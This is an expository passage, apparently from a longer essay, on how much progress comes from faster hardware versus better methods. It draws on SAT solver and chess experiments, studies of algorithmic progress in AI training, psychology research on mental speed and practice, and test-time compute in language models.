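The new machine alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. Two speed-ups that only multiplied could have produced this result, because the number of problems solved need not rise in proportion to speed. If most of the problems needed a speed-up of several thousandfold, either hundredfold gain alone would solve few of them, while the combined ten-thousandfold gain would solve most.

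The solvers also differed widely in how much they gained from the new machine, which the averages don't show. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, so two decades of hardware progress barely helped it. Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 solver competition, solved 195 problems on the new machine but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the other two modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. How much a faster machine helps therefore depends on the program, and two solvers with the same purpose can give very different estimates.

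They also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written several generations of SAT method in a uniform style. The oldest method tries a value for one variable, works out what must follow, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A method from the late 1990s also works out which combination of choices caused each contradiction and records a rule against it, so the search never tries that combination again. Knuth's version of the old method solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one. His version of the newer method solved 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one.

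A blind search gains little from speed, as its growth rate would suggest. But when a second program simplified the formulas first, even the old method went from solving 4 problems on the old machine to 45 on the new one, more than the newer method solved on the old machine.

The choice of problems probably favoured the software team. Fichte and colleagues rejected many recent competition problems because they were too large for the old computer. They limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory, although the new machine had 128 gigabytes, and excluded solvers that use many processors at once. These choices made the comparison possible, but each removed an advantage of modern hardware. Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems or solvers could give a different result.

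Chess has a common rating scale, which makes old and new programs easier to compare. In the LessWrong forum post *Measuring hardware overhang*, Michael Hippke estimates that the chess program Stockfish, running on a 1994 desktop processor, could have matched the level of Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He estimates that better algorithms improved play as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would have, or about ten years of hardware progress.

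A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, widens the estimate to between a hundredfold and a thousandfold. It gives Stockfish 8 a rating of 3,400 on current hardware and about 3,000 with the compute of a 1997 home computer. The post calls Stockfish 8 the strongest program of 2020, but it came out in 2016, so the gain by 2020 was probably larger.

Hippke had run new software on old hardware. The AI researcher Paul Christiano then asked how much compute an old program would need to match a modern one. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke searched a long-running rating list that included a program from 1997, but found no old program running on a modern machine. The two comparisons may give different answers because each doubling of search adds less to a program's strength than the one before. An old program may therefore need far more extra compute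 to match a new one than the new one could lose and still match the old one.

For some tasks, better algorithms can't make up for slow hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke found that chess programs built on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than conventional ones do. He adds that nobody could run a self-driving car on an Atari, however good the algorithms, because it has too little memory and would take too long to respond.

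### How typical the large gains are

Many people competed for decades to write better solvers and chess programs, so progress there may be unusually fast. To get a broader sample, Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and identified 113 *algorithm families*, each consisting of the known methods for one problem. They counted a new method as an improvement if it lowered the growth rate of the worst-case running time and still gave exact answers. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

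Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. For example, the obvious way to find the best arrangement of a search tree takes exponential time. In 1971 Knuth found a method that takes about n² steps, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker published one that takes about n log n.

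For the families in between, the comparison with hardware depends heavily on the size of the problem.

| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

For the median algorithm family, improvements don't outpace hardware until the problem has about a trillion items. Ho and colleagues cite the survey as finding that 30 to 43 percent of algorithms outpaced hardware at a problem size of one million, but the 43 percent figure applies only at a size of one billion.

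How much a better method speeds up a search depends on the number of points searched. Finding a point's nearest neighbour by checking all n points takes n steps, while a better method takes about log₂ n. The better method is about 15 times faster with 100 points (100 / 6.6) and nearly 4 million times faster with 100 million points (100 million / 26.6).

Sherry and Thompson also checked whether algorithms with better growth rates tend to need more work per step, which would cancel part of the gain. They could compare the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families, and found almost no sign of such an increase. A few fast algorithms for multiplying matrices are exceptions, and they need so much extra work that nobody uses them.

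The survey may still underestimate progress, because a method can improve enormously in practice without a better worst-case guarantee. The newer SAT method still takes exponential time in the worst case, so its growth rate hardly reflects the rise from 4 solved problems to 98. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reports that the ellipsoid method for linear programming is guaranteed to run in polynomial time but has never performed well on real computers. Researchers replaced it with new versions of the older simplex method, which lack that guarantee, and got astonishing results. Half of the families may have made little theoretical progress while programmers made them much more useful through approximation and tuning.

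Time is also a poor measure of some advances. According to the 2010 report to the US president, quoted in StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's Wall* (2011), progress in speech recognition and translation is hard to quantify because it involves quality as much as time. If the old program cannot produce a decent translation at any speed, the new program's improvement cannot be expressed as a speed-up.

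### AI training and gains that need scale

For AI models, researchers usually count calculating steps, or compute, instead of running old machines. They choose a level of performance and compare how much compute an old and a new method need to train a model to that level. If the new method needs a tenth as much, its *compute-equivalent gain* is 10. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019, training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, took 44 times less compute.

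Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate for language models. They fitted a statistical model to 231 systems, using each one's size, amount of training text, date and success at predicting words. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. The compute actually used grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it accounts for about 58 percent of the doublings from the two sources combined.

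The figure of 22,000 is much less certain than it looks. Halving every eight months for nine years gives about 12,000, and reaching 22,000 requires halving every seven and a half months. The confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, so the gain over nine years could be anywhere from about 200 to 3 million. Ho and colleagues also say they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000, and that some recent innovations might bring little or no benefit to small models.

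Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) identifies another problem, which is that developers' choice of how much compute to use may depend on how good their algorithms are. His summary of the note, *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, explains that the estimate of progress is too low if better algorithms go with more compute in the same year, and too high if they go with less.

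Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the ideas behind the factor of 22,000. They trained small models, reversed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the innovations saved less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7 over the models in use before 2017, but a model with all the changes showed a gain of only 7.9. So the product rule can fail even between two ideas, presumably because several innovations partly solve the same problem. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total for small models was below 100.

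They then trained models of different sizes and found that one innovation, the *Transformer*, became more valuable with scale. Before 2017, many language models used the *LSTM*, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer instead compares each word directly with the others. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level.

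A gain can grow in this way when two methods improve at different rates. Suppose the LSTM's avoidable error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ as its compute C rises, and the Transformer's falls in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, with b larger than a. To match a Transformer with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to

C^(b/a)

and the gain from switching grows in proportion to C^(b/a − 1). If b is 20 percent larger than a, the gain becomes ten times larger whenever compute grows 100,000-fold. The Transformer also has an advantage that this comparison leaves out. It can process a whole passage at once during training, while an LSTM has to take the words in order, so a Transformer can make better use of many processors.

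Another innovation that depends on scale is the rule for dividing the computing power used in training between a larger model and more text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and the amount of text should grow together. The two rules give similar results at the sizes the OpenAI researchers had tested, but the older one wastes more computing power as the total grows.

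Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to about 1.3 × 10²² steps, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They obtained a gain of 352 times from the move to Transformers, 3.7 from the Chinchilla rule, and 2.6 from everything else. The product is about 3,360, and the first two account for 88 percent of it when measured in doublings. Ho's 22,000 is 6.5 times their total. Their comparison of yearly rates makes the gap look larger than it is. They assign Ho's figure to the eleven years from 2012, or 2.5 times a year, but compare their own rate of 2.1 with 2.83.

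These results depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is more than a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the multipliers are sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, and that nobody has spent years learning to scale LSTMs as people have with Transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore overstates their result by calling it conclusive, but the small-scale experiments give direct evidence that the gain grows.

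### Who gets the credit

A gain that depends on scale belongs partly to the idea and partly to the compute, and no measurement can separate them completely. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the innovations together are worth a factor of about 20 at 10¹⁶ steps and 3,360 at the 2023 budget. Suppose a developer starts with LSTMs and 10¹⁶ steps. If she adopts the new methods first, she gains a factor of 20. When she later buys 1.3 million times as much compute to reach the 2023 budget, she gains a factor of 1.3 million, multiplied by a further 168 because the methods now work better. If she buys the compute first, she gains only the factor of 1.3 million, and then a factor of 3,360 when she adopts the methods.

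The developer gets the same result in either order. The extra 168 is credited to whichever change comes second, but she gets it only if she makes both. Ho and colleagues handle a similar problem by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. This shares the credit fairly, but it is a convention, and it doesn't show what either change alone would do for her.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the training compute and C the resulting capability, with

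C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Raising A to 100 leaves C unchanged, because in this model better algorithms add nothing until there is enough compute to use them. Raising T to 100 instead makes C ten times larger, and raising both makes it a hundred times larger. The paper also suggests that cause and effect may run the other way, and that researchers found ideas suited to large budgets because budgets were growing.

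The pairing formula for the long sum has the same property, and a person who only added short lists would think it a minor trick. AI researchers with small budgets may make the same mistake. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that helps a small model only modestly, or even hurts it, could be valuable on a large one, and that people without enough compute might never find out.

Scale also affects how fast progress appears to be. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. In those figures, algorithms appear to have improved by a factor of 21,400 if compute grows as it did from 2017 to 2025, but by a factor of only 155 if compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ steps. The apparent rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all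 have the same added feature, which halves the compute they need. These algorithms improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because their advantage over ordinary Transformers is always a factor of two.

More recent estimates disagree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates in which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead tracks the model that reached each level of a capability index with the least compute, and finds that the requirement falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, halving every two to three months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the usual assumptions can alter an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

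Much of what researchers attribute to algorithms may come from better training text. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author J. Han used the swapping design to test this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They compared the contributions of published model-building recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that data accounted for most of the improvement. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion word fragments from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers were filtering text from the whole internet, in some cases with a program that predicted which pages would improve a model.

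Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Their experiments were fairly small, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, small experiments miss most of the benefit of the best ideas about models. Better filtering is also a kind of method, since someone had to work out what makes a page useful, though collecting more text is not.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that seventy years of AI research show compute matters most in the long run. General methods that exploit computation, he writes, have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers usually plan as if their compute will stay fixed, so adding their own knowledge seems the best way to improve a program. This helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and a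 simpler approach that can use more of it takes over.

Sutton's first example is Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of moves and disappointed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks that learn which features to detect. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute they get.

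Differences in method matter even if compute wins in the end. Sutton compares one kind of method with another, and the methods that won were themselves new ideas. People had to invent the Transformer and learning from self-play. Sutton allows for this when he writes that massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". Andy Matuschak's notes on the essay, *Rich Sutton*, describe the successful researcher as someone who identifies a structure that makes better use of large amounts of compute.

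The swapping experiments support this reply. Knuth's version of the oldest SAT method solved no more problems on hardware two decades newer. More compute helps only a method that can use it, and finding such a method can take a long time. Ho and colleagues describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. He kept it at its original size but trained it with techniques nobody knew in 1989, and it made 60 percent fewer errors.

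The reply leaves much of Sutton's lesson intact. He gives advice about which ideas to look for, and the record in chess mostly supports him. Stockfish 8 still judged positions by rules that people had written and adjusted over many years. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and the program became considerably stronger. But the chess results also show how much compute good ideas can save. Sutton credits massive search for Deep Blue's victory, yet Hippke estimates that later programmers could have matched it with a hundredth of the compute or less.

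Faster machines also help people find better methods. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, most of which need too much computation to test until hardware improves. If so, methods that run on many processors should keep improving quickly, because parallel hardware has kept growing, while methods that need one fast processor should improve more slowly than they used to. Stockfish's developers work much as the post describes, testing each proposed change by having the old and new versions play thousands of games on volunteers' computers and keeping it only if the new version does better. Someone who then runs the finished program on a 1994 processor will attribute the whole gain to software, although nobody could have played all those test games in 1994.

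## Mental speed and method in people

Psychologists have asked for more than a century whether people who reach answers sooner take the same mental steps faster or take different steps. They measure speed with tasks so simple that everyone does them in nearly the same way. They study method by watching people practise a harder task for weeks or months to find out what changes as performance improves.

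### Reaction times and test scores

In a simple reaction-time test, a person presses a button as soon as a signal appears. A choice test has several signals, each with its own button. Psychologists correlate the times with intelligence scores. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1, and its square is the share of variation that the two measures have in common. A negative correlation here means that people with shorter times tend to score higher.

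Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The average correlation between time taken on speed tasks and intelligence was about −0.24, so the two shared roughly 6 percent of their variation. The link was weakest for simple reaction time, at −0.22, and reached −0.40 for a choice among eight signals.

Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, tested 2,196 people from the Glasgow area who were about 30, 50 or 69 years old. Within these age groups, the correlations between intelligence scores and simple reaction time ranged from −0.27 to −0.32. When people had to choose among four buttons, the correlation strengthened with age, from −0.44 to −0.47 to −0.53. Pooling the three groups strengthened it further, to −0.58, because older people were both slower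 and lower-scoring. Studies that mix ages can therefore exaggerate the link.

Their intelligence test had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, or about nine seconds a question, so quick people could have scored higher just by attempting more questions. *Process differences as a function of test modifications* (Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman, 2022) describes a long disagreement over whether intelligence is mainly speed or level, meaning how hard a question someone can answer at all. Many current models include both. *More than just 1 g*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes a widely used family of models in which processing speed and short-term memory are among several broad abilities below general intelligence.

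In an inspection-time test, two lines of clearly different lengths flash on a screen, a pattern then covers them, and the person says which was longer. They can take as long as they like to answer, so the score doesn't depend on how quickly they press a button. The score is the shortest exposure at which they are almost always right. Across studies of more than 4,100 people, this score's correlation with IQ was −0.30, or −0.51 after a correction for measurement error and other distortions.

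Some people use a strategy on this test, such as watching for apparent movement when the pattern replaces the lines. The corrected correlation was −0.60 among people who used a strategy and −0.77 among those who didn't. So method affects scores even on a test that psychologists designed to measure speed. Nettelbeck (2001) concludes in *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities* that inspection time reflects basic abilities that contribute to intelligence but does not measure the speed of any single mechanism.

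### Timing the brain's responses

A reaction time includes the time taken to see the signal, decide what to do and move a finger. In *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017) timed these stages separately by recording electrical activity from the scalps of 122 people aged 18 to 60. The participants pressed a key when a cross appeared, judged whether a digit belonged to a short list they had just seen, and judged whether two letters matched. Each signal produces a series of waves in the recording. Waves that peak after about a tenth of a second reflect early processing of what the person sees, while those that peak after two to four tenths reflect later work, such as evaluating the signal and updating memory.

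Reaction speed correlated with general intelligence at 0.43, much as in earlier research. The later waves peaked earlier in more intelligent people, with a correlation of −0.89, which corresponds to about 80 percent of the variation. The early waves peaked slightly later in more intelligent people, but this link was weaker. Schubert and her colleagues conclude that intelligent people have faster higher-order processing rather than faster brains in general.

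The figure of −0.89 estimates the correlation that perfect measurement would give. Single recordings of brain waves are noisy, so the researchers used a statistical model to extract what each person's timings had in common across three tasks and two sessions, about eight months apart. A simpler model gave −0.78, or 61 percent of the variation. The main model did not meet the researchers' own threshold on one of two measures of fit. They relied on the more favourable measure, arguing that such measures are too strict for small samples. Correcting for age made no difference, and the correlation was still −0.83 when they left out tests of speed and counted only tests of reasoning.

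We can learn little about method from this result, because the researchers chose very simple tasks, partly to keep differences in strategy small. The tests were like timing two people who both have to add numbers one by one.

The differences in speed were also modest. On the digit-list task, the last of the later waves peaked after 374 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 75. In someone quicker than about five people in six, it therefore peaked only about a fifth sooner than average. That seems too small a difference to explain directly why one person can solve a problem that another can't. Schubert and colleagues suggest an indirect effect, in which faster processing helps people clear irrelevant information from working memory, the few things someone can keep in mind at once. Someone slightly faster could then handle problems with more parts.

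### An experiment with nicotine

A correlation cannot show that speed causes intelligence, since something else may cause both. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tested whether speed causes intelligence by giving people nicotine or a placebo through the skin, with neither participants nor experimenters knowing which. Nicotine shortened reaction times and the delay before a later brain wave on a memory task, but the researchers found no effect on intelligence test scores. They suggest that structural features of the brain make some people both faster and more intelligent.

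The conference summary *Faster equals smarter?* gives results for 47 people who were each tested with nicotine and with a placebo. If nicotine had no effect, differences as large as those found would occur by chance 2.6 percent of the time for reaction time, 1 percent for brain-wave timing and 7.8 percent for the intelligence tests. The last figure is just above the usual cut-off of 5 percent. The estimated effect on the intelligence tests was 0.05, not much smaller than the 0.08 for reaction time on the same scale. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that nicotine has no effect on intelligence test scores.

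The experiment may also have been too small to detect the effect that the speed theory predicts. Suppose the drug brought the brain wave forward by 10 milliseconds, or 0.13 of a standard deviation, and speed is the whole cause of the 2017 correlation. Multiplying 0.13 by the correlation of 0.89 gives a gain of 0.12 standard deviations, or about two IQ points, which a study of 47 people could easily miss.

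Nicotine may affect how well people perform as well as how fast. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* reports a Copenhagen experiment in which 24 non-smokers answered faster but less well on nicotine. However, *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance*, which pooled 41 placebo-controlled studies, found benefits for several kinds of performance. If the drug makes people faster but less accurate, the two effects could cancel out on an intelligence test. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence against a simple causal chain from speed to intelligence.

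Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, favour an explanation based on the brain's wiring. Thicker and better-insulated nerve fibres carry signals faster, and more densely packed fibres carry more signals at once, so good wiring could produce both quick responses and good reasoning. Schubert and Frischkorn also cite studies that followed children and adolescents over time, in which fibre quality drove changes in speed, speed drove changes in working memory, and working memory determined how reasoning developed. Speed could therefore help reasoning develop over many years, even if a few hours of extra speed do nothing for an adult.

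### Speed and caution

People can also answer sooner by being less careful. Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, measured speed separately from caution in 1,185,882 people who had taken an online test. The participants sorted words and faces into two categories by pressing one of two keys.

The researchers used the *diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence. Evidence drifts towards one answer at an average rate v, and the person responds when it reaches one of two limits a distance a apart. A higher v means greater mental speed, and a larger a means more caution. Seeing the signal and pressing the key take a further time t₀. If the evidence starts midway between the limits,

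average response time = t₀ + (a/2v) × (eᵃᵛ − 1)/(eᵃᵛ + 1)

chance of a correct answer = eᵃᵛ/(eᵃᵛ + 1)

In the harder half of the test, the averages were v = 1.58, a = 1.91 and t₀ = 0.38 seconds. Putting these into the formulas gives a response time of 0.93 seconds, close to the 1.00 seconds people took for correct answers. The formulas also show what would happen if only one quantity changed.

| Person | Response time | Correct answers |
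|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.93 seconds | 95% |
| Half the caution | 0.57 seconds | 82% |
| Twice the mental speed | 0.68 seconds | 99.8% |
| A thousand times the mental speed | 0.38 seconds | nearly 100% |

The careless person responds sooner than the one who thinks twice as fast, and we can tell them apart only by their errors. The last row is another example of Amdahl's rule, since deciding a thousand times faster doesn't reduce the time needed for seeing and pressing.

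Average response times in the study grew longer from about age 20, but mental speed rose until about 30 and stayed roughly level until 60. Middle-aged people answered more slowly because they were more cautious and took longer to see the stimulus and press the key. The researchers compared people of different ages on a single task and did not follow anyone as they grew older.

The study did not measure intelligence, but Schubert and Frischkorn report correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 between v and intelligence in other research. They also describe a direct test of whether faster brain responses raise intelligence by raising v. In that test, v accounted for only a negligible part of the link between brain response speed and intelligence.

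Even v reflects what people have already learned as well as how fast their brains run. In the easier half of the test, the keys grouped words and faces in a way that matched associations many people already had, so people gathered evidence faster. Their average v was 2.10, a third higher than the same people's average in the harder half.

*Mental speed across the life-span*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that standard techniques would have taken well over a year to estimate everyone's values. They instead used a new method, a specially trained neural network, which needed about eight hours of training and a day of calculation.

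### Seventy-nine digits

Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, at a rate of one a second. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that one student raised his limit from 7 digits to 79 in more than 230 hours of practice. The student was Steve Faloon himself, and in *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, published in Nautilus, Anders Ericsson describes him as a typical undergraduate. Faloon reached 38 digits after about six months and 70 a year later (Chase and Ericsson, 1979).

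Faloon, a keen runner, turned groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, which was then close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he often treated it as someone's age. He then arranged the groups into larger groups, so he always knew which one came next.

Two changes to the task showed that his elevenfold gain came almost entirely from the method. Early in the training, when the experimenters chose digits that did not work as running times, his span fell almost to where it had started. When they switched from digits to letters, he could remember about six, although a faster or larger memory would have helped with letters too.

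Even expert runners who code 3526 as a running time can reliably recover only the first two digits, and people with very long digit spans also look for other patterns. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* (1987) taught a complete system to two people with ordinary memories. They learned to turn digits into historical dates or concrete nouns and store these along a familiar route they imagined, and they practised doing this faster. With training, they could reproduce strings of 80 to 90 digits, at rates that rose from one digit every ten seconds to one a second.

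The speed training was necessary because a code that takes three seconds to form is useless if a new digit arrives every second. Method and speed worked together here, as new solvers and new machines did in the SAT experiments. The switch to letters shows that Faloon did not do it through speed alone, although speed alone could have produced the same result. Someone thinking a thousand times faster would have nearly 17 minutes of their own time between digits and could learn the list by ordinary repetition.

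In a later report, Chase and Ericsson explain such feats by proposing that working memory grows with skill, because experts store information in long-term memory with cues that let them retrieve it almost at once. People who excel at mental arithmetic often have digit spans two or three times the normal size, and Chase and Ericsson cite expert telegraphers who could lag 15 to 20 words behind the Morse code they were hearing. A reader of Egan's interview doubted that a notebook could make up for a small working memory. This evidence partly answers that doubt, because a good method can greatly enlarge working memory, but only for the material that the method fits.

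### Practice and changes of strategy

When people repeat a task, the time it takes usually falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists describe this with a *power law*,

time for one attempt = B × N⁻ᶜ

where B is the time for the first attempt, N is the number of attempts so far and c sets how fast the person improves. If c is 0.3, ten times as much practice halves the time. A tenfold improvement then takes about 2,150 times as much practice.

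Delaney, Reder, Staszewski and Ritter (1998) studied people practising mental arithmetic and grouped their attempts by strategy. The power law fitted each strategy better than it fitted the task as a whole. People improved smoothly while they kept to one strategy, and the curve for the whole task combined several such curves.

Donner and Hardy (2015) found a similar pattern in 25,280 individual learning curves, each with 500 measurements, from four cognitive tasks. Averages over many people looked smooth, but individual learners' curves were fitted better by several power laws joined end to end. At a join, performance typically dropped briefly and then rose above its earlier level. Donner and Hardy interpret the joins as changes of strategy. They inferred this from the shape of the curves without observing the strategies directly, so some joins may have had other causes, such as a change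 in motivation.

People may keep an inferior method for years partly because of the drop at the join. Someone who types quickly with two fingers will be slower for weeks after switching to touch typing. A mind running a thousand times faster would get through those weeks in minutes. It could also fit a thousand times as much practice into the same calendar time, but with c at 0.3 this would cut the time per attempt, measured on its own clock, by a further factor of only about eight. It would gain more by using the extra time to try new strategies, if it thought of them.

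### A narrow range of speeds

Differences in human speed are small next to the speed-ups in the thought experiments. Der and Deary's 30-year-olds took an average of 539 milliseconds to make a four-button choice, with a standard deviation of 72. Someone two standard deviations faster than average is only about 1.7 times as fast as someone two standard deviations slower. Even in the online test with over a million participants, the slowest person's average time for correct answers was only 16 times the fastest person's, and part of that gap must come from caution and inattention.

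Differences this small can't directly account for very large gaps in achievement. Suppose one mathematician proves in a month what another would need ten years to prove. The gap is a factor of 120, or nearly seven doublings, and thinking twice as fast accounts for only one of them. Small advantages may accumulate, though, because a child who thinks slightly faster may learn slightly more every year and reach adulthood with much better methods. The studies of children's development fit this explanation. Speed would then be one cause of the gap, but most of the difference between the two adults would lie in what they have learned.

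Extending the human data to much faster minds can give almost any result, depending on the assumed relation between speed and score. Among the 30-year-olds, a correlation of −0.44 means a reaction time 72 milliseconds shorter goes with a score about 6.6 points higher, if we convert the scores to the IQ scale. If the relation is a straight line, reducing reaction time to zero adds only 49 points, so an infinitely fast mind would have an IQ of about 149, which some living people exceed. If each doubling of speed adds the same number of points, a thousandfold speed-up would add about 340 points. The two assumptions are nearly indistinguishable within the human range, and IQ scores have no clear meaning so far above it.

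The correlations also compare different people, whose brains differ in much more than speed. Even if general intelligence measures how efficiently a brain works, as Pinker thinks, people with efficient brains may have better wiring as well as quicker responses. Aaronson's thought experiment changes only the speed of Einstein's brain. Of these experiments, the nicotine study comes closest to that, because each person took the tests both with and without the drug, but the speed-up was tiny and the drug may have had other effects.

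## Experiments that give AI models more time to think

A researcher can give an AI model more time to think without changing anything else about it, which is very hard to do with a person. The same trained model does more calculation before it answers. Researchers call this calculation *test-time compute*, to distinguish it from the compute used in training.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can use extra compute in series by writing a longer *chain of thought*, the reasoning that comes before the answer, where each token can build on all the earlier ones. Or it can use the compute in parallel by making many separate attempts at the same problem. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.

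### What more attempts can do

The usual measure of parallel attempts is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with chance p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of answering correctly on each attempt, it has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer in 1,000 attempts. If its chance is one in a billion, it needs about 700 million attempts for a 50 percent chance of success, and if its chance is zero, more attempts don't help.

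A model that makes a thousand attempts at once produces the same answers as one that runs a thousand times faster and makes them one after another. So pass@1,000 also measures how much a thousandfold speed-up would help a mind that forgets each attempt before starting the next. Most people would gain more from the same speed-up, because they often learn from a failed attempt what to avoid.

Researchers make N attempts at each problem, count the C correct ones, and work out the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the N include at least one correct one. They then average this chance over all the problems in a test.

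A language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so its chance of writing any particular solution is never exactly zero. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct solutions are so unlikely that they would not appear in any practical number of attempts. Even after 256 failures in a row, the chance of success per attempt could still be about 1 percent. In these experiments, "unsolvable" therefore means that the model did not solve the problem within a certain number of attempts.

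### Why some problems need a chain of steps

A Transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, one after another. A model with 80 layers gets 80 steps in sequence, however hard the question is. If it has to answer immediately, running it a thousand times faster only produces the same answer sooner. If it writes out its reasoning first, each token becomes input for another pass through the 80 layers, so 1,000 tokens allow up to 80,000 steps in sequence.

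According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that the range of problems a Transformer can solve depends on how many intermediate tokens it may write. If that number can grow as a polynomial in the size of the problem, Transformers can solve exactly the problems that have a polynomial-time method. The 2026 paper also describes a related result by Li and colleagues, that a chain of thought lets a Transformer with a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as they grew.

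The network of logic gates described earlier is a problem of this kind. A model can work through a network of any size if it writes down one gate's output at a time. If it must answer in one pass, it runs out of layers when the network is deep enough, unless someone finds a way to split the chain of gates into parts that can be computed at the same time. More attempts don't solve this, because every attempt has the same number of layers. If the network has 100 final outputs, a random guess gets them all right about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

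Here more thinking changes what a model can do as well as how soon it does it. The chain of thought works like Egan's notebook, and the universality claim would lead us to expect something similar. But the theorem shows only that weights encoding the right procedure exist, and training may not find them. It also implies that no Transformer can solve a problem that needs exponentially many steps by writing only polynomially many tokens.

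### Exchanging training for thinking

Experiments on exchanging training compute for thinking compute, and the reverse, began with games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, where two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, and Jones varied the size of this search from 1 position to 512. With ten times as much training compute, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search.

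Jones wondered whether performance would jump at some point, which might show that a network had found a key insight. Performance improved smoothly instead, though he warns that Hex may be unusual. A smooth curve could also come from many small insights, like the hundreds of modest ideas that improved integer programming.

A Hex program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. The same odds apply in a toy contest where each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. Playing Hex might therefore amount to picking the best from a pool of strategies whose size depends on compute, although Jones says the match could be a coincidence. Each extra row on the board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If that trend continued, a millionfold increase in training compute would allow a board only about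 seven rows wider.

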